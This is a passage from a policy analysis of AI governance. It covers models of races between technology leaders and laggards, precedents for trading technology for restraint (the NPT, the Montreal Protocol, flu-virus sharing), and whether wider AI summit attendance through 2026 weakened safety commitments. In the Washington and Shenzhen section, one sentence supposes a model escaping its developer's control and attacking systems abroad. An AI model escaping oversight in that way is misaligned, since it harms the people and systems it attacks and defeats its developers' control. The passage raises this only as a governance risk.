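The result reverses when enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology still has a fair chance of winning. Such a laggard takes risks even while it is behind, and becomes more careful as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues therefore caution against a general rule about widening or narrowing gaps between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

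None of this is a strong argument against giving Kenya's hospitals access to a good model, because Kenya is not a close rival of the United States and a model that answers medical questions would not make it one. The result applies more to a country that already has chips, engineers and a reason to fear the leader in AI.

In the same model, sharing safety research can make a disaster more likely, at least between rivals. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both sides hold back while one is ahead if deploying their most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If safety research cuts that risk to 15%, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises. A larger improvement in safety would reduce the danger, so Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait before sharing a partial improvement.

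### Why paying a rival may not work

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion paper still in preliminary draft, gives a more hopeful view of trading technology for restraint. In the trade it describes, the leader shares some of its discoveries with the laggard, which gives up its own research in return. Both avoid a race, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

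Under some conditions, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one behind, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. At three behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken.

Sharing technology can win cooperation where cash payments fail. If the laggard took money to stop its research, the leader's new discoveries would widen the gap until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would rather race while it still has a chance, so it rejects the deal. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the gap doesn't grow. The laggard can still threaten to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

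Access through an API probably has the same weakness as cash, since the recipient can use the model without learning how to make one. For an AI agency, O'Keefe wants benefits that a supplier can withdraw, so that recipients keep their promises. But a recipient that learns nothing from the benefits has no way to hold the supplier to its own promises.

Most developing countries are too far behind to threaten a race. In the model, the leader may still share technology with a distant laggard, but only if it badly wants to avoid the accidents that the laggard's own research could cause. Few officials in Washington or Beijing worry that Zambia will train a frontier model, so a bargain with Zambia would need another basis.

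### What the nuclear bargain bought

The best-known attempt to trade technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to prohibit transfers of nuclear weapons technology to new countries. States without the bomb objected that the superpowers would keep theirs and offer nothing in exchange. Several of these states could build one, so the superpowers had to take the objection seriously. The text that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 included Article IV, which promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

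It is less certain that the promise persuaded countries to join. Stafford and Trager cite another scholar, Swango, who argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside it. Countries that could get the technology without joining had less reason to join.

Suppliers later made membership in the treaty more valuable. In 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries, did the same in 1992. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that offers of nuclear technology were effective in persuading states to join the treaty. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to get technology from Western suppliers. Egypt has since turned to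 Russia for its reactors, without accepting the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. A rival supplier with easier terms increases what a country can get without accepting stricter rules, and China could become such a supplier for AI.

About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons but only nine have them, a much better outcome than President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason, because the United States also promised to protect allies such as Japan and West Germany. The countries that most wanted a bomb were the hardest to persuade. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

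The direct aid was also small. In the early 2020s the IAEA asked its members for about €90 million a year for its Technical Cooperation Fund, which supports projects such as cancer treatment, pest control and water management. Split equally among the roughly 150 countries and territories in the programme, that would be about €600,000 each. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, but most of the money for safeguards, around €150 million a year, comes from members' compulsory dues. Developing countries have long asked for technical cooperation money to be "sufficient, assured and predictable".

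Governments would not give up nuclear weapons for €600,000 a year, so permission to buy reactors, protection by allies and the knowledge that neighbours were also under inspection must have mattered far more. An AI agency that offered only training courses and a few computing credits should therefore not expect to match the NPT's results.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Nuclear assistance might even have encouraged the weapons programmes it was supposed to prevent. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving help were more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

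*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had left out. It found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that transfers of more sensitive materials and technology were an important influence on which countries acquired nuclear weapons.

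These findings are hard to interpret, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help. Fuhrmann's study also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, so the treaty may have counteracted the effect of the help.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link for nuclear power. Miller compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000:

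| | Years observed | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

Countries with a reactor at either stage seem more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme, but that estimate rests on about four cases. One of them is Iran, where construction had stopped when the weapons programme began. After Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40% higher in countries with a nuclear energy programme, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The odds were about seven times as high in countries with an industrial base as in those without one.

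The countries that did seek weapons succeeded at similar rates, four out of nine with an energy programme and three out of eight without. Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for the tests to detect a modest effect. The study also covers a narrower subject than Fuhrmann's, whose data include more than 20 countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

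Miller thinks a civilian nuclear programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue. Reactors give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch, and a country that imports its fuel has more to lose from sanctions. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme may do better without a nuclear energy programme. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected Iraq to start with a reactor.

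Hymans (2011) goes further and reverses Fuhrmann's conclusion, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' capacity to build weapons.

The research gives good reason to distinguish between kinds of civilian help, though it does not show that all such help is dangerous. A data centre that depends on foreign chips and updates gives outsiders some of the visibility and leverage that Miller describes, while downloaded weights and training know-how give them almost none.

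### Refrigerators, plants and viruses

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Developing countries used relatively little of these chemicals at the time, but China and India expected to make many refrigerators, and neither would join without financial help. In 1990 governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set it at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

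Richer countries pay according to a scale based on their UN dues, and they negotiate the total every three years. For 2024–2026 they agreed on $965 million, or about $320 million a year. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending. If promised help does not arrive, a developing country can notify the others that it cannot comply, and it faces no penalty until they meet to consider its case.

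In the formula's terms, the fund paid C, and its rules reduced p. The protocol also reduced G by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals.

Two features of the chemicals made this easier. Manufacturers had found substitutes, so a country could give up the old coolants and still have refrigerators. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

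The Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources has raised far less. It leaves payments mostly to individual contracts, so nobody has a reliable total, but one of its best-known successes suggests the scale. In 2019 South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed to pay the Khoi and San peoples 1.5% of the price farmers receive, for their traditional knowledge of the plant. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000), roughly what the Multilateral Fund spends in 20 hours.

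Countries that supply genetic resources often have little bargaining power, because a company may find the same plant across a border or in an old collection, or may need only a genetic sequence from a public database. In 2025 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity launched the Cali Fund for voluntary contributions from large companies that profit from such sequences, at a suggested rate of 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue.

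Developing countries had a stronger bargaining position over flu viruses, because rich countries needed samples to protect themselves. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses promptly and the companies that use the WHO's laboratory network contribute $28 million a year. Manufacturers have also signed contracts that should give the WHO access to about a tenth of the vaccine they produce in a flu pandemic.

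The WHO's members tried to extend the idea to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that. Governments left the detailed terms to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, due in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. In the negotiations, many developing countries wanted binding contracts before anyone used their samples, while countries with large drug industries wanted more flexibility. The United States, which has the largest drug industry, left the WHO in January 2026.

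### How frontier AI compares

AI has no fund with the predictable income of the Multilateral Fund. The proposed UN Global Fund for AI would depend on voluntary contributions, and a country can hardly pass a costly law if it is relying on money that may not arrive next year. Even if donors fully financed the fund, they would be paying for development and would not necessarily get any restraint in return.

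Inspectors can partly verify restraint by checking chips and large data centres. But AI produces nothing like a banned gas, which outsiders can detect when it drifts across a border, so they depend more on suppliers' records and on access to the site.

A country that agrees not to train frontier models can still use somebody else's, which is a good substitute for many purposes, much as a refrigerator factory can use another coolant. The country gives up little if it wants tutoring and medical advice, but a lot if it wants independence. Substitutes also help countries that refuse to join, because a free open model makes the supplier's offer less valuable. This was less of a problem for the ozone negotiators, since a country outside the protocol had trouble buying the chemicals.

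The suppliers' needs are less clear. A country with large data centres, such as Malaysia, can offer to keep out customers whom a supplier distrusts. A country with hardly any advanced chips can mostly promise not to do things it cannot do yet. Such a promise can still be valuable. China and India won their fund because of what they were going to do, and if training keeps getting cheaper, many more countries will eventually be able to host dangerous projects. An early agreement would also be easier to reach, because governments forgo a programme more readily than they close one that already employs people.

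### Why the leading states may not pay

Suppliers will pay for a recipient's restraint only if it is worth more to them than the benefits cost, and if they cannot get it for less. If 100 countries each received the $100 million a year in the invented example, the total would be $10 billion a year, about 30 times the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget. Suppliers could afford this, since it is little more than 1% of what the biggest American AI companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

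In the ozone case, the United States had good reason to think so. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. No government has an accepted estimate like this for AI safety in developing countries, and the current American administration dismisses the most serious dangers. Each supplier can also let the others pay, since safer AI would protect them all.

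Refusing to sell is often cheaper than paying for cooperation. The American chip rules of November 2026 already push data centres to turn away Chinese customers, and offer the data centres nothing in return except continued supply. This may not produce wholehearted cooperation, but it gives officials in Washington little reason to ask Congress for a large fund to pay for benefits.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, explain why governments and companies are reluctant to share the benefits of AI. Governments treat AI as a matter of national security because it has military uses, so they restrict its spread. Companies see low profits and regulatory risks in poorer countries. The lack of common rules on intellectual property and transparency adds to mistrust. Wiaterek and Snoeij also argue that rivalry between the United States and China turns sharing into a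 contest for influence, as with much foreign aid.

Rivalry can also make suppliers more generous, as it did with nuclear technology. But a supplier competing for allies will be reluctant to punish an ally for breaking safety rules, because the ally could turn to a rival. Recipients may then get benefits without doing much for safety.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough market power to demand better terms, and they name India, OpenAI's second-largest market, as a candidate. India could probably win a good deal for itself. It is less clear why India would use its bargaining power to help Malawi, unless a group of countries negotiated together, as the Group of 77 does at the UN.

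Modest exchanges could begin without any of this. In return for early access to a strong closed model, a developing country's cybersecurity team could report the flaws and attacks it finds. Some of these might later affect banks in the supplier's country. If the supplier cut off access, the reports would stop too, so both sides would have a reason to continue.

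## Whether wider summit attendance changes what is decided

A cybersecurity team in Nairobi could get early access to a strong model through a deal with one company, but terms that bind every supplier would require an agreement among governments. Most developing countries had no seat at the first international meetings on frontier AI, though many more take part now. Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In July 2026 the United Nations added the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all its members.

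### From 28 countries to 163

| Meeting | Countries invited or present | Countries signing | Developing countries | Participants | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, by invitation | 28, plus the EU | 10 signed | About 100 | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | At least 28, by invitation | 27, plus the EU | 9 signed | Leaders online, ministers in person | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
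| Paris, February 2025 | About 100 present | 58 at the close, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | 18 signed | Over 1,000 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Over 100 present | 85 to 91, including some organisations | At least 20 signed | 300,000 to 600,000, including visitors | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva (UN), July 2026 | 193 invited, 163 present | No signed text | At least 98 or so present | Over 3,000 | Co-chairs' summary |

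The figures for developing countries in New Delhi and Geneva are minimums. About 65 UN members are high-income countries, so even if all of them had gone to Geneva, nearly 100 of the 163 delegations would have come from developing countries.

Published attendance counts for Geneva differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss news report from the opening day, gives over 170 countries. The co-chairs' summary, published later, lists 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The summary's figures are safer to use, because the higher numbers probably include people who registered but didn't attend.

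Reports of the number of signatures on the New Delhi declaration range from 85 to 91. The highest figure comes from Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), published three weeks after the summit, and it covers "countries and international organizations" together, so the number of countries alone must be a little lower. Estimates of attendance differ even more. Brookings says India let in 300,000 people, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, perhaps because that figure counts some people once for each day they came. Most attendees were visiting what Brookings calls "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and had no part in drafting the declaration.

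### How hosts widened the meetings

Britain, as host, chose the 28 governments that attended the Bletchley Park summit, including those of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A country it left out had no way to insist on a place. The Seoul summit worked in much the same way, but the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU also issued their own declaration on the first day. Developing countries signed only the ministers' statement on the second day.

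India co-chaired the Paris summit with France and then hosted the next one in New Delhi, the first in the series held in a developing country. It was also the first that people could attend without an invitation. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, told Brookings this was a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

The UN doesn't have to choose which countries to invite, because its members attend by right. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that they also asked governments and others to volunteer as co-chairs of the discussions on each theme. Six months of consultations brought in more than 1,500 written submissions, which gave a say to people who could not travel. The UN offered some support for those who wanted to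 attend.

The Geneva meeting was open to all 193 UN members, but thirty sent no delegation, and the United States took part only at working level, through an adviser in the White House science office.

### Forty seats for scientists

The General Assembly also created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Tanner and colleagues report that the members come from all five UN regions and that the selection covered 140 countries.

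The Assembly's rules allow at most two members of any one nationality on the 40-seat panel, so it must include at least 20 nationalities. The United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the biggest AI supercomputers, can hold no more than four seats between them. Regional balance is a weaker guarantee for poor countries, since the UN's Asia-Pacific region includes Japan as well as Nepal.

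The members can describe problems but have chosen not to recommend policies to governments. The co-chairs told the Geneva meeting that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The members' first report still covers both parts of the dual mandate. It warns that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also attributes the divide between countries to their unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, not just to their unequal access to the finished product.

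### What the texts commit governments to

The early summit texts are the strongest on frontier risk. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and its signatories promised to study the dangers together. In Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. Sixteen companies also made the most specific promise of the summit series there, saying they would publish safety frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

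The Paris statement calls for AI to be safe and trustworthy but says little about catastrophe. The New Delhi Declaration treats safety mainly as a condition of adoption, calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and economic benefits. The Geneva summary is broader and vaguer. Its four areas of agreement, as listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, include weighing AI's opportunities against its risks and protecting children from harm. The EJIL: Talk! article notes that delegations often called for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

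Access, by contrast, became more prominent. It took up only part of one paragraph in the Bletchley text, which welcomed policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. The first priority listed in Paris was making AI accessible in order to narrow digital divides. The New Delhi summit was mostly about spreading AI, and its declaration cites the "unprecedented potential" of wide adoption for economic and social development. The Geneva summary calls access to relevant technologies and resources, along with sustained investment, "essential".

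None of the texts specifies how much any government will pay. Funding has been announced separately. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in developing countries, starting in Africa. In Paris, France and a group of foundations and companies started Current AI, a $400 million fund for AI in the public interest. In New Delhi, Guterres asked for $3 billion for the global AI fund, but the declaration committed nobody to that target. The American delegation there brought several new ways to finance AI exports, but these help foreign buyers pay for American technology.

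Only a few commitments clearly came from a developing country. India, as host, proposed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources, and the New Delhi Declaration mentions it. India also persuaded frontier companies to promise more testing of their models in different languages. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India were among the governments that backed Current AI, though France led it.

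A less certain example is the Geneva summary's statement that countries need to build capacity and not rely on "access alone". The Group of 77 had argued this in Geneva, but the scientific panel had made nearly the same point, and the co-chairs could have taken it from either.

Access is also the most likely subject of a real commitment at the UN. The EJIL: Talk! article identifies universal access to AI, along with governments' ability to set conditions on it, as the recurring theme in Geneva and one that "could actually deliver some commitments". Human rights divided the delegations much more. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not. Uruguay included them in its own statement but left them out when it spoke for the Group, because a joint statement has to satisfy every member. The co-chairs' summary did include human rights,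 which was easier because nobody had to sign it.

### Did breadth dilute safety?

The summit texts covered catastrophic risk less as more countries joined, though wider attendance may not have caused the change. Governments, unlike most other groups, put capacity-building first in their submissions to the Geneva Dialogue, so a meeting of more governments will probably spend more time on capacity-building.

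But the simplest version of this explanation, that developing countries pushed safety off the agenda in Paris, doesn't fit the numbers, because their share of the signatories had fallen. They made up 36% of the signatories to the strong Bletchley text (10 of 28), 33% in Seoul and 31% in Paris. Paris, where safety lost most of its prominence, had 31 more signatories than Seoul, and 22 of these were high-income countries, mostly in Europe.

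American policy is a better explanation. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vice President Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. The United States, which wanted less regulation, did not sign the Paris statement. Britain, which had started the summits to discuss frontier risk, also refused, saying that the text did not go far enough on national security and global governance.

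In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios repeated that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, but the American delegation signed the declaration. Brookings takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Any host who wanted an American signature in 2026 had to keep the text non-binding, whether 28 countries attended or 100.

Hosts' interests mattered too. Britain had built the Bletchley summit around frontier risk and wanted to lead in testing models. France wanted investors, and President Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI around the Paris summit. India wanted to show how it uses AI in public services across its 22 official languages. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as continuing a shift at Paris away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national champions. That shift therefore began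 under a rich host, before any developing country had held a summit.

The claim that wider attendance diluted the summits' focus on safety is about half right. Developing countries had a different first priority, and wider meetings would probably have given more attention to access even if Kamala Harris had won the American election. Wider attendance is much less likely to have removed the safety commitments. A large meeting that the United States attended while supporting strong safety rules would be a good test, but none has taken place.

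Wider attendance may also have brought safety to the UN, which used to pay little attention to it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among experts and officials in July 2026, in which several took a fairly positive view of the Geneva Dialogue. Participants thought that the scientific panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. A delegate from a country without an AI safety institute could hear about the loss of human control from a panel that the General Assembly had set up, and may find that more persuasive than a warning from a British minister.

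### A seat without a say

The other objection is that a country can attend without influencing anything. If the Geneva Dialogue had seven hours of plenary meetings on each of its two days, and every delegation spoke once, each would have had about five minutes, with no time left for companies, scientists or campaigners. That is long enough to state a position but not to negotiate a text, and the Dialogue had no text to negotiate.

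In New Delhi, the strongest complaints came from civil society. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office, welcomed the end of the invitation-only format but criticised the dates, which overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan and kept some people away. She also said that organisers had left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. Nelson made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

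Companies found it much easier to be heard. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, warned in New Delhi that companies were coming to control the meaning of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". Her warning seems justified about "sovereignty". Kratsios told the summit that independent nations need strategic autonomy, then recommended American chips and models as a way to achieve it.

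Still, Kratsios's speech is evidence that hosting has some effect. Brookings notes that he did not present the full American package as right for every country. He spoke about partners' own national goals, and the United States announced a programme to include their leading AI companies in its export packages. An American official had little reason to talk like this at Bletchley Park. India gained more by choosing the subject, the speakers and the first draft than it had by signing three earlier texts. But few developing countries can afford to host a summit this large, and India was already a market that American companies badly wanted.

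Executives of frontier AI companies have found better venues than the UN's main hall. Three weeks before the Geneva Dialogue, the heads of frontier companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at Evian. The summit's agenda included supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and the idea of access for "trusted partners" came up on the sidelines. Hardly any of the 163 delegations that went to Geneva took part in those conversations, although India, Kenya and three other guest countries joined the summit's discussions.

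The G7, a smaller group, did no better on safety. Its main project on frontier AI is the Hiroshima process, under which companies are asked to report how they manage risks. The group updated the process in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts from Evian, according to Tanner and colleagues. The most detailed AI commitments at Evian concerned children, such as adapting a chatbot's language to a user's age. The summit included only seven members, all rich, and five guest countries, yet it produced no new limits on frontier models.

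Some developing countries have chosen to join smaller groups. In late June 2026, ten countries joined Pax Silica, the American group on supply chains, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to chair the UN Dialogue. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that several countries in the group wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. A finance ministry that needs the next model soon has good reason to seek access from Washington, because speaking at a meeting in Geneva won't provide it.

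A commission launched in July 2026 gives leaders from poorer countries more direct contact with AI companies. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda started the AI for Good Global Commission with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, along with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The companies and the presidents already agree on that, so the commission has yet to show whether a president can change an executive's mind about who gets the strongest models.

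### Washington and Shenzhen

Some of the important meetings of 2026 involved only two governments. Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in September. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two sides agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI.

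American officials then raised expectations for the November talks in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a plan to share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Both would be useful. If a model escaped its developer's control in one country, engineers in the other, once alerted, could close off the systems it was likely to attack.

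After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, American officials publicised an agreement on military AI. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. This goes further than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also covers the chip restrictions and trade, but mentions no progress on the alert channel.

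Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or what it means for a person to be involved, and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in some sense. Even with definitions, neither side could easily check what the other's software does.

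Even so, the agreement addresses a danger that larger meetings had only discussed. Guterres had renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva Dialogue in July, but only the American and Chinese delegations could have promised anything about their own armed forces. Developing countries attended the Dialogue but were not present when the agreement was made.

Developing countries would have had questions to ask in Shenzhen. An AI incident that starts in California or Hangzhou could reach a payment system in Nairobi within minutes, and the announcements do not cover whether anyone would warn Kenya. The American and Chinese governments could easily share alerts with other countries. They also said nothing publicly about access, except that Bessent wanted American companies to keep their lead and Chinese buyers to get nothing better than Nvidia's H200 chip.

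This is strong evidence that attending a summit does not give a country power over what is decided, at least on frontier risk. The larger meetings still have some use before Washington and Beijing agree. Tanner and colleagues' participants doubted that the UN General Assembly could achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. But if they do agree on a method, other countries will need somewhere to adopt it, and the Dialogue is the only AI forum where all of them can. One participant compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor.

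### Two meetings in 2027

The second Global Dialogue, informed by the panel's next annual report, will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. People without diplomatic status may find it harder to attend than in Geneva because they will need American visas. The General Assembly has so far approved only this one further session, although the panel has a three-year mandate. Governments that want the Dialogue to continue will therefore need a new mandate, and developing countries can use their votes to influence that decision.

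The next summit in the original series follows on 21 and 22 June, also in Geneva. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity for all and the safe use of AI. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the summit. She ran CERN, the European physics laboratory, until 2025.

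Switzerland says it wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries, and its preparatory events are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results. The rule on sponsors answers one of the complaints about New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo also asked for dates that suit people from different regions, a role for civil society in designing the agenda, and help with visas and costs in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. If Switzerland spent a tenth of its budget on travel, at an assumed 4,000 francs a person, it could bring 150 people, or two each from 75 developing countries.
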